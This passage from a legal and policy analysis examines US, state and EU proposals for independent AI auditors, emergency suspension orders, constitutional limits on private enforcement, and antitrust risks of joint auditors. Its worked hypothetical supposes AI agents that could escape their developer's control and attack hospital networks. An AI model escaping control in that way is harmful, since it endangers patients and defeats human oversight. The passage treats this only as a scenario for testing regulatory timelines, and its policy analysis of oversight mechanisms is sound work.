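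Within 14 days of receiving a report, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later decides that an earlier approval no longer holds, perhaps because the model has gained a new ability, it must file a supplementary report within seven days.

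An IVO may refer any breach of these duties to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who have asked for referrals. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary does not have to act on the referral and can also act without one.

The Secretary can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and it lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order, which requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the final order as often as the facts justify, but each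 renewal requires a new finding.

A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The Commerce Department runs the hearing itself, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Until there is a final order, the developer can challenge the provisional one in court only by arguing that the law is unconstitutional. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

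### One case on a calendar

Suppose the bill is in force and the hypothetical developer with the late alarms has had just over $5 billion in revenue in the past 36 months.

| Date | What happens | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO reports that alarm reviews are inadequate and recommends an automatic pause when alarms wait longer than a day | A report at least every six months |
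| 15 March | The developer misses the deadline for its reply | 14 days after receiving the report |
| 25 March | The developer replies, ten days late | A fine of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million |
| 28 March | The IVO gives its opinion that the reply is inadequate | Seven days after the reply |
| 31 March | The developer reports to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report | 30 days after receiving the report |
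| 10 May | The IVO determines that the company's agents could escape and attack hospital networks | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| 13 May | The IVO refers the case to the Secretary | 72 hours after its determination |
| 15 May | The Secretary suspends all agent work by the model | A provisional order, lasting until 29 June at the latest |
| 20 May | The developer asks for a hearing | Ten days after receiving the order |
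| 19 June | The Secretary upholds the order after the hearing | 30 days after the request |
| 22 June | The Secretary issues a final order | 90 days, until 20 September, unless renewed |
| 24 June | The developer sues | The court sets a schedule within ten days |

The Secretary has to act quickly after the hearing, because a provisional order lapses seven days after the decision even if the 45 days are not over. In this case, the order would have lapsed on 26 June. If the developer won its lawsuit in August, it would have lost about three months of agent work.

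A developer that ignored the provisional order for 30 days could be fined up to $300 million, at $10 million a day. For a company with $5 billion in revenue over 36 months, that is 6 per cent of its revenue for the whole period. Such a company takes in about $4.6 million a day on average, so the maximum daily fine for defying an order is more than twice its daily revenue, while the maximum for breaching the audit duties is a little over a fifth of it. A year without an IVO could cost $365 million in fines, surely much more than an IVO would charge.

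The fines are less of a threat to a larger company. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it might find it profitable to keep a suspended model running and pay fines of $10 million a day. But the bill also makes it a crime to wilfully violate an order or direct a violation, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The attorney general can also get an injunction without showing irreparable harm, which an auditor enforcing a contract would usually have to show.

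### Can a developer refuse a correction?

If the developer had replied on time but told the IVO that it would not introduce the automatic pause, the bill probably would not let anyone fine it for refusing. No clause requires the developer to make the corrections that the IVO recommends. The daily fine of up to $1 million applies to a developer that fails to retain an IVO, give it access, answer it, obtain an extra assessment that the Under Secretary orders, file its reports or publish the IVO's report. It also applies to a developer that misleads the Under Secretary in a report.

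The government could argue otherwise from two passages. Under one, "corrective action obligations" cover a developer's internal use of its models, which implies that such obligations exist. The other requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But the second passage is in the part of the bill about licensing IVOs, so it may refer to corrections by the IVO. A court would probably hesitate to impose a large daily fine based on either passage.

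A developer could still be punished for some refusals. The Under Secretary will set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and rejecting a correction might breach one of them. A developer must also follow its own framework or face a separate fine of up to $1 million a day. This creates a bad incentive, because a company that adds the automatic pause to its framework and then fails to carry it out can be fined, while one that openly refuses may not be.

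The refusal might not become public, because the developer has to publish the IVO's original report, with redactions, but its reply and the IVO's opinion of that reply go only to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could order another assessment but not require the developer to introduce the pause. Only the Secretary could impose restrictions, and only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

The size of this gap depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, the risk has to be present, but the disaster does not have to be near. A Secretary willing to rely on that reading could suspend any model with seriously inadequate safeguards, but a more cautious one would wait for signs that a disaster was close, and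 might wait too long.

Congress could close the gap by requiring the developer either to make each correction or to get the Under Secretary's approval for an alternative. Making an IVO's recommendations binding without any government decision would be simpler but would invite a constitutional challenge.

### Support for the FRONTIER Act, its loopholes and its status

King argues that the bill will age well because it leaves technical methods to the IVOs instead of writing them into law. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, welcomed the "competitive marketplace" of verifiers that the bill would create. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King, although Bullock had judged the previous draft harmful overall.

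That draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden a much wider range of state laws, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed that part. The FRONTIER Act would still stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. King describes this as a limit on new state laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois audit would then probably disappear, which would be a loss mainly if the federal audits started late or a federal official enforced them weakly.

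King also found two loopholes. First, a developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a company that spent $12 billion on research before selling anything would not need an IVO. Nor would it need the yearly audit, which also has a revenue threshold. The Secretary could still suspend its models, but no IVO would be checking them for danger. Second, the Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model could fall outside the law.

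King expects competition to improve IVOs, since no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive one. This is true, but developers may also prefer an IVO that rarely recommends costly corrections. The bill guards against this mainly by letting the Under Secretary revoke an IVO's licence.

The bill has support from both parties but had made little progress by September. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

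### Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill requires outside evaluators to assess developers and to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

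The two bills use similar thresholds for harm but differ in who decides. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, since the department would have to prove the danger, but the wording favours the developer.

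Evaluators would register with the department but not need a licence. They could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also choose their IVOs, but an official could at least reject an applicant with weak methods.

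In the case of the escaping agents, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend the model on 15 May and hold a hearing afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prepare its evidence and persuade a judge while the agents kept working. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but probably not in a technical dispute where they may not defer to anybody. If the developer had also picked a lenient evaluator, the department might have little evidence.

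Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. But he agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to.

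Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He also pointed out that in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

Anthropic had a recent reason to fear abuse. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to get government approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control laws. After such an order, a company might well want a judge involved before the next one.

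The FRONTIER Act would address this fear differently, by making the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still try to use export controls by citing another reason, and a hostile Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days before a court could review the evidence.

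One reason to let the Secretary act first is that a delay in stopping a dangerous model could kill many people, while an unjustified 45-day suspension would cost a developer a lot of money. The FRONTIER Act could still protect developers from abuse, without leaving a dangerous model running, by letting a court review a provisional order within a week or so. Mowshowitz also wants a formal procedure that developers can quickly challenge in court.

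The draft may also be weaker than people expected from Anthropic's public position. In June the company called for governments to have legal authority to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal. The October draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim reported that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

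Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and the automation of AI research. After the criticism, Cimino said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He did not promise to drop the requirement to go to court. The text was a proposal for discussion that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, not a bill before Congress.

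### New York and Massachusetts

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the developer followed its own framework, as in Illinois, and also whether its redactions were lawful and its public statements accurate. If the invented developer's chief executive had told reporters that staff reviewed every alarm within a day, the verifier would have to report that this was untrue.

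The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary of its report. The state could inspect the full, unredacted report. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for some time after they leave.

The New York bill has no procedure for suspending a model. The attorney general could seek the same maximum fines as in Illinois, and refusing to hire a verifier would count as a violation. The FRONTIER Act's fines grow daily, so a developer that went without an auditor for a year could owe far more under it than for a first violation in New York. The New York bill went to the state Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. Any bill that has not passed when the legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026 has to start again.

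Developers disagree about the Massachusetts bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic and two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, supported the version the state Senate passed. Anthropic's head of state government relations wrote that it "raises the bar on AI safety" while leaving room for innovation. OpenAI objected to the bill's language on AI and suggested a requirement closer to Illinois's. In early September the bill was before a conference committee, where members of both chambers try to agree on a single text.

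If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, states could not require their own catastrophic-risk audits of developers. The audit rules in the New York bill and any similar rules in Massachusetts would therefore have no effect.

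## Constitutional and competition law limits on private bodies that punish

A federal law that let auditors suspend AI models on their own authority would be hard to defend in an American court, because judges limit how far the government may hand public power to private bodies. The law would be safest if a public agency reviewed a sanction before it took effect. Developers that set up an auditor by agreement avoid this limit because they are not using public power, but they may break antitrust law if the auditor punishes one of their competitors.

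### Coal producers and telephone fees

In 1935 Congress let American coal companies regulate one another. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, the agreement bound the other companies in the scheme. Companies that stayed out had to pay a heavy tax. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it "delegation in its most obnoxious form". The law presumes that officials are disinterested, but these rules came from private businessmen who might gain by harming their competitors.

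Congress tried again in 1937. Coal companies could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could now approve, reject or change each proposal. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), although the companies had as much to gain as before.

The Court applied the same rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies a fee to subsidise service in poor and rural areas, and a private company prepares the financial projections used to set the fee. Under the FCC's rules, the projections could take effect if the agency did nothing for 14 days. The Court still found that the FCC was in control, because it could always change the figures first. But the private company was "just doing arithmetic", and an AI auditor has to use far more judgment. The case therefore gives clearer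 support for letting auditors advise an agency than for letting them make the decisions themselves.

### Private punishment in horse racing

These three cases were about prices, hours and fees, but the main recent dispute about private punishment comes from horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and track safety. The Authority and a private partner that handles doping cases can investigate trainers, demand records, search stables, impose fines and bans, and sue for injunctions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, supervises the Authority.

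By June 2026 the racing authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings on its website. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) described a vet who forgot to remove two buckets of a newly banned substance from his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer two weeks after the ban began, and the racing authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. Nobody claimed he had tried to use the substance on a horse. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

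Horse owners, racetracks and several states sued in different parts of the country. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the FTC could not change the racing authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and every appeals court that has considered the amended rulemaking process has upheld it. The courts then split over enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the racing authority, as a private body, could not have the power to investigate and punish. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had already upheld those powers, and the Eighth Circuit also did so in *Bill Walmsley v. FTC*.

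On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*, the question in the Fifth Circuit case was whether the enforcement provisions were unconstitutional on their face, meaning in every possible application. Two courts have ruled so far, and both reached the same results as before. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law on 17 December in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), and the Fifth Circuit struck down its enforcement provisions on 11 June 2026.

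### Is a later review enough?

The two courts mainly disagree about the value of review after punishment. Anyone the racing authority punishes can appeal to an administrative judge and then ask the FTC to review the case afresh. Judge Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, thought this came too late. By then a private body has already investigated the owner, searched his property, charged him, tried him and fined him, and the penalty applies during the appeal unless a judge or the FTC pauses it. An owner who settles may never reach the FTC.

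He compared the racing authority to a group of car enthusiasts whom a city allows to pull over and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the mayor can cancel a ticket later, the enthusiasts are the ones enforcing the speed limit.

The Sixth Circuit replied that a sanction is not final until the FTC has had the chance to review it, and that the FTC can write rules for the racing authority and could require it to ask permission before every investigation. In September 2025, the racing authority had proposed a rule that would require it to get the FTC's approval before issuing a subpoena or filing a lawsuit. Because the challengers attacked the whole law at once, the government only had to show that some uses of it were valid. The court gave the example of a jockey filmed whipping a horse too much. That case needs no search or subpoena, and the FTC can review the penalty before it becomes final.

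The Fifth Circuit seems to have the better argument about what the law gives the racing authority, since an agency may leave its supervisory power unused for years. But the Sixth Circuit was right to be wary of striking down every use of a law because some uses may be invalid. Congress could satisfy both courts by requiring the agency's prior approval in an AI law, rather than leaving the agency to add that requirement later.

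Duncan also explained why the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that disciplines stockbrokers, may be different. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can enforce the rules itself, take away FINRA's role, and remove its directors for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over the racing authority, which Congress named in the law. A system with several licensed AI auditors would be closer to FINRA's position if an official could revoke their licences and enforce the law without them.

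Meanwhile, the racing authority keeps working in most of the country. In July, FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reported that the Fifth Circuit had put its own ruling on hold and that the Eighth Circuit had not yet issued a new decision. Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court on 15 May to overturn the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to the Court's docket in *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority responded on 28 August, according to its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026). The Court has a strong reason to take a case about private enforcement, since two appeals courts disagree about whether a federal law is valid.

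### Alpine Securities and sanctions that cannot be undone

A case about a single sanction gives clearer guidance for AI. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, of repeatedly breaking an earlier order, and tried to expel it through a fast-track hearing. Brokers can hardly operate outside FINRA, so expulsion would have closed the firm. A broker normally doesn't have to pay a FINRA fine while it appeals to the SEC, but an expulsion takes effect immediately.

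In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court found that Alpine would probably win its argument against immediate expulsion, and that the firm might no longer exist if the SEC reviewed the case a year later. It let FINRA's own hearing go ahead, though one judge would have stopped that too.

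The Sixth Circuit approved of this approach, writing that a company could challenge a particular sanction if the racing authority forced it to shut down before the FTC could review the decision. So even the court most favourable to private enforcement leaves room for a challenge when later review would be useless.

Suspending an AI model may do similar damage. A court can order a $1 million fine repaid with interest, but customers who switch to a competitor during a three-month suspension may not return. The most useful test for a private auditor's sanction is therefore whether a public agency reviews it before it takes effect. A sanction reviewed in advance would probably survive a private-delegation challenge. Otherwise, its validity may depend on how much harm it does before any review and which court hears the case.

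### An auditor that refers, decertifies or fines

An auditor that only refers cases is in the strongest legal position. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to suspend a model after an auditor refers a case. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, where *Alpine* is binding, but the auditor has no power comparable to FINRA's power to expel members.

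Congress could still create a constitutional problem in a referral system by requiring the Secretary to suspend every model an auditor named, because the Secretary would then have no real say in the decision. The Fifth Circuit objected to a similar arrangement in 2022, when the FTC had to approve any horseracing rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise.

Inspections could also be open to legal challenge, because the Fifth Circuit counts searches and subpoenas as public enforcement. A safe law would let the auditor request records but leave an official to punish refusals. American law already requires listed companies to hire private accountants, and few people would call an accountant's request to see the books a federal search. An auditor with its own power to search a data centre would be easier to challenge.

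The legal limits on an auditor's power to withdraw a certificate depend largely on what the developer loses. In Connecticut's pilot, the developer loses only a piece of evidence that might help it in certain lawsuits, which is a small loss. The federal rule on private delegation does not govern state programmes, but state constitutions often contain similar limits. In 1997, for instance, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that charged cotton growers for its work killing boll weevils, a crop pest.

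A federal certificate that every developer needed in order to operate would be much riskier. Withdrawing it would resemble FINRA's expulsion of a broker, though a developer that could quickly get a certificate from another auditor would lose less. College accreditation is a partial precedent for a strong certificate. A college that loses its accreditation from a private body can lose access to federal student aid, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed Florida's claim that this gave accreditors too much public power. But a college may still operate without federal aid. The law could keep an AI developer's certificate valid until a government official confirmed the withdrawal, and let the official suspend the model within hours in an emergency.

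Fines are the hardest power to give a private auditor. The Fifth Circuit would reject a fine that a private auditor imposed before an agency had reviewed it. The Sixth Circuit might accept one if the agency could pause it and review it from scratch. A mistaken fine can also be refunded, which is easier than rebuilding a business. But fines raise questions about biased judges and the right to a jury. The auditor should instead recommend an amount and let the government ask a court to impose it.

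None of this applies to a purely private contract. If Anthropic agreed to stop a model whenever METR told it to, METR's power would come from Anthropic, not the government. The distinction is less clear when the government requires the contract. Everyone in thoroughbred racing has to sign an agreement to follow the racing authority's rules before taking part. They have little real choice, since refusing would keep them out of the sport, and the Sixth Circuit left open whether signing gives up any constitutional rights.

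### The right to a neutral judge

Public review also does not excuse a biased initial decision. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court considered an Alabama state board that licensed optometrists and whose members all had private practices. The Alabama Optometric Association, a body of independent optometrists, filed charges with the board against optometrists employed by Lee Optical, a chain of opticians, on the ground that working for a corporation was unprofessional. Nearly half the optometrists in Alabama worked for corporations. If the board revoked their licences, its members could expect to gain many of their patients.

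The Court agreed that this financial interest disqualified the board from hearing the charges, even without proof that any member had decided dishonestly. The same objection would apply if a state let a panel of Anthropic engineers with shares in the company decide whether to suspend an OpenAI model, because OpenAI's customers might move to Anthropic.

Courts tolerate a stake in the outcome more readily in an accuser than in a judge. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), a restaurant company objected that a federal office could use child labour fines to cover its enforcement costs. The Supreme Court allowed this because the official who set the fines acted like a prosecutor, and a separate judge heard any dispute. By that reasoning, an auditor that refers a case could have somewhat closer ties to the industry than one that decides it. Avoiding such ties is still better, because an official may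 rely heavily on the auditor's account.

The horse owners made a similar argument about bias, and even the Fifth Circuit rejected it. The law reserves five of the nine seats on the racing authority's board for people from outside the industry and bars anyone with a financial interest in racehorses. Duncan noted that the challengers' only evidence of bias was biographies of board and committee members. An AI auditor could therefore probably employ former OpenAI or Google staff, but would be wise to make them sell their shares.

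Constitutional rights to fair treatment mostly restrict the government, so they would not normally apply to an auditor that works only under contract. The Sixth Circuit declined to decide whether the racing authority's investigations count as government action. A legislature that gives an AI auditor public powers should assume that these rights apply to the auditor's investigations.

### When a fine requires a jury

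A developer facing a fine may also be entitled to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a hedge fund manager and his firm had this right when the SEC sought to fine them for misleading investors. The agency had imposed a $300,000 penalty after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Seventh Amendment preserves juries in the kinds of lawsuit that English common law courts once heard. The Court applied it because the case concerned fraud, which those courts heard, and because the penalty was meant to punish the defendants rather than repay investors.

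Agencies can still impose some fines after *Jarkesy*. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created safety duties that did not exist at common law. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case without overruling it, and lower courts have disagreed about how much of it still applies.

The hypothetical developer with 140 late alarms could face either kind of claim. If it told investors that staff reviewed every alarm within a day, a penalty for that false statement would closely resemble the one in *Jarkesy*. A penalty for breaking a new statutory duty to review alarms within a day would be more like the one in *Atlas Roofing*. The Supreme Court may soon move this boundary. Law360's *Up Next At High Court* listed a case for the Court's November 2026 sitting on whether the Labor Department can use in-house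 courts to fine employers of temporary farm workers.

Judges have traditionally granted injunctions without juries, so the right to a jury is unlikely to delay an urgent order to stop a model, though the government might have to wait a year or more to collect a fine. The Seventh Amendment also binds only federal authorities. In Illinois, the attorney general has to go to court for a penalty anyway, and whether the developer gets a jury would depend on the state's constitution.

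### The Meroni doctrine in Europe

The amount of discretion the private body has matters more in European law. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run much of a scrap metal scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a bill it received under the scheme, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour in 1958.

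The court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could check against objective criteria, not wide discretion to make policy. It also held that the private bodies had to meet the duties that the High Authority would have had itself, such as giving reasons and facing review in court.

The court has since applied the doctrine less strictly to public agencies. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when the financial system is under threat. The legislation set conditions for a ban, and the courts could review any ban the regulator imposed. The judges also stressed that the regulator was a public body that the EU legislature had created, unlike the two private bodies in *Meroni*.

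The AI Act seems to respect these limits, because the independent experts who evaluate general-purpose models only report to the Commission. If the Commission let them decide whether to recall a model, they would have to weigh the model's risk against the harm a recall would do to millions of users, and *Meroni* forbids delegating that kind of discretion.

*Meroni* may not apply directly to notified bodies, because the EU legislature gave them their power to withdraw certificates and member states authorise them. They also mostly check products against published requirements. However, the AI Act requires a system's remaining risks to be "acceptable", and notified bodies have considerable freedom to decide what that means. Detailed technical standards would reduce this freedom and make their decisions easier for courts to check.

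### Dress designers, stockbrokers and steel pipes

When developers create the auditor themselves, the main legal risk comes from antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may usually refuse to deal with another for almost any reason, but when competitors agree to refuse, courts may treat the refusal as an illegal boycott.

In the 1930s a group of New York dress designers, the Fashion Originators' Guild, tried to stop shops from selling cheap copies of its members' designs. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, and members refused to sell to shops that did not. The guild inspected shops, audited its members' books, ran its own tribunals, and fined members who broke the boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against the guild, calling it an "extra-governmental agency" and holding that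 the boycott would be illegal even if copying the designs was against the law. Competitors therefore cannot justify a private system of punishment just by showing that the people they punish did something wrong.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law for excluding a securities dealer without a fair procedure. Harold Silver, a dealer in Dallas, relied on direct telephone lines to members of the exchange. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut the lines and refused to tell him why. The Court found that federal securities law gave the exchange some room to discipline people, but not to exclude a dealer without notice, reasons or a chance to reply.

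Even a body with good rules breaks the law if a company with a stake in its decisions gains control of them. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt. In 1980 it considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

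In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic conduit sued a steel conduit company that had packed a standards association's meeting with people recruited to vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The steel company argued that it had been lobbying the governments that adopt the code, which American antitrust law generally protects. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. An AI developer may tell a joint auditor's standards committee that a competitor's method is unsafe, but it should not pack the committee with its own employees.

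### What active state supervision means

Competitors can sometimes escape antitrust law by acting for a state. Courts require the state to have clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation, and if the regulators are themselves competitors, the state must also actively supervise them.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise it, even though North Carolina law called it a state agency. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons began whitening teeth for less money, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, without asking any other state official to review them. The salons largely left the market.

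The Court said that adequate supervision requires an official who does not compete in the market to review the substance of the decision, not only the procedure behind it, and to have the power to veto or change it. An unused power to supervise is not enough. The Sixth Circuit applied a less strict standard when it considered the racing authority, giving weight to what the FTC could do in future.

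California's working groups on auditors will include engineers from competing AI companies. The groups should cause little legal difficulty as long as they advise a state agency that makes its own decisions. If California instead let those engineers disqualify auditors or developers, an official would have to examine each disqualification on its merits.

Only states can confer this kind of immunity. A national industry body would need protection from Congress, either stated in a statute or implied by a federal regulatory scheme that clearly conflicts with antitrust law. The developers that discussed a joint testing body in 2026 looked to FINRA as a model, but FINRA disciplines its members under a detailed federal law and SEC supervision, both of which a private agreement among developers would lack.

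### Five developers and one failed audit

Suppose five developers that account for most sales of frontier models set up a joint auditor. They also share a library of methods that attackers use against AI models and a pool of computing power that they rent together at a 10 per cent discount. They agree that any member that fails the audit will lose access to both until it passes. The auditor finds that one member, Elm, left 28 per cent of its alarms unreviewed for too long, when the limit was 5 per cent, and the other four cut Elm off.

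Elm sues and claims that it lost $200 million in profit. If it wins, antitrust law triples the damages to $600 million, and Elm could collect the entire sum from any one of the four.

A judge would probably not condemn the agreement automatically. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative for office supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that a joint body's expulsion of a member is not automatically illegal unless the body has market power or exclusive access to something competitors need. Otherwise, courts weigh the agreement's actual effects under the "rule of reason". The decision softened *Silver*, since a missing hearing no longer decides the case by itself.

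Under the rule of reason, Elm would first have to show that losing these resources substantially harmed competition, not just Elm. This might be difficult if Elm could rent similar computers elsewhere for slightly more. It would be much easier if the pool had taken most of the advanced chips on the market, so that Elm had to delay its next model for a year and customers had one fewer supplier.

The four developers would then have to justify the exclusion. They have a good argument for keeping Elm out of the library, because a member that ignores its alarms might not notice if criminals broke in and stole the attack methods, and nobody would contribute to a library that leaked. The failed audit is a much weaker reason to deny Elm the discount on computers, so that part of the agreement looks more like a punishment, or a way to slow down a competitor.

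The developers would probably lose if they argued that they meant to slow Elm down because faster competition makes AI more dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had banned its members from competing on price, on the ground that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers may defend a safety rule by showing that it makes their joint work possible or their products better, but not by arguing that reducing competition is itself a benefit.

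If the developers offered a valid justification, Elm could still win by showing that a milder measure would have worked nearly as well. The others could perhaps have let Elm consult the library on a secure computer at the joint auditor's office. Several other details would also affect the result:

| Detail | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges Elm | Auditors with no stake in any developer | Engineers from the other four |
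| The standard | A published limit that applies to all five | "Adequate" monitoring, which the auditor defines afterwards |
| Procedure | Notice, reasons and an appeal | A cut-off without explanation, as in *Silver* |
| Reach | The members stop sharing their own resources | The members tell cloud companies and customers to drop Elm |
| Length | Until Elm clears its backlog | Permanent |

The fourth row is probably the most important. If the four developers tell outside suppliers not to deal with Elm, their agreement starts to resemble the dress designers' boycott, and a court might condemn it without weighing its effects.

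The developers can reduce the risk by asking the Justice Department, before they begin, whether it would object to the plan, although a favourable answer would not stop Elm from suing. A 2004 law also limits damages to the actual loss for qualifying standards bodies that notify the government of their work. But the law does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body, so Elm could still seek triple damages from the four developers.

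Similar questions would arise under European competition law. In *European Superleague* (2023), the Court of Justice considered rules that let the football bodies FIFA and UEFA block new club competitions and punish the clubs and players that joined them. FIFA and UEFA organised competitions themselves, so they had a reason to keep others out. The court found the rules unlawful because no transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria limited how they could use this power. A joint AI auditor controlled by a few large developers would need such criteria before it could safely exclude anyone in Europe.

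## What proof and procedure a sanction needs

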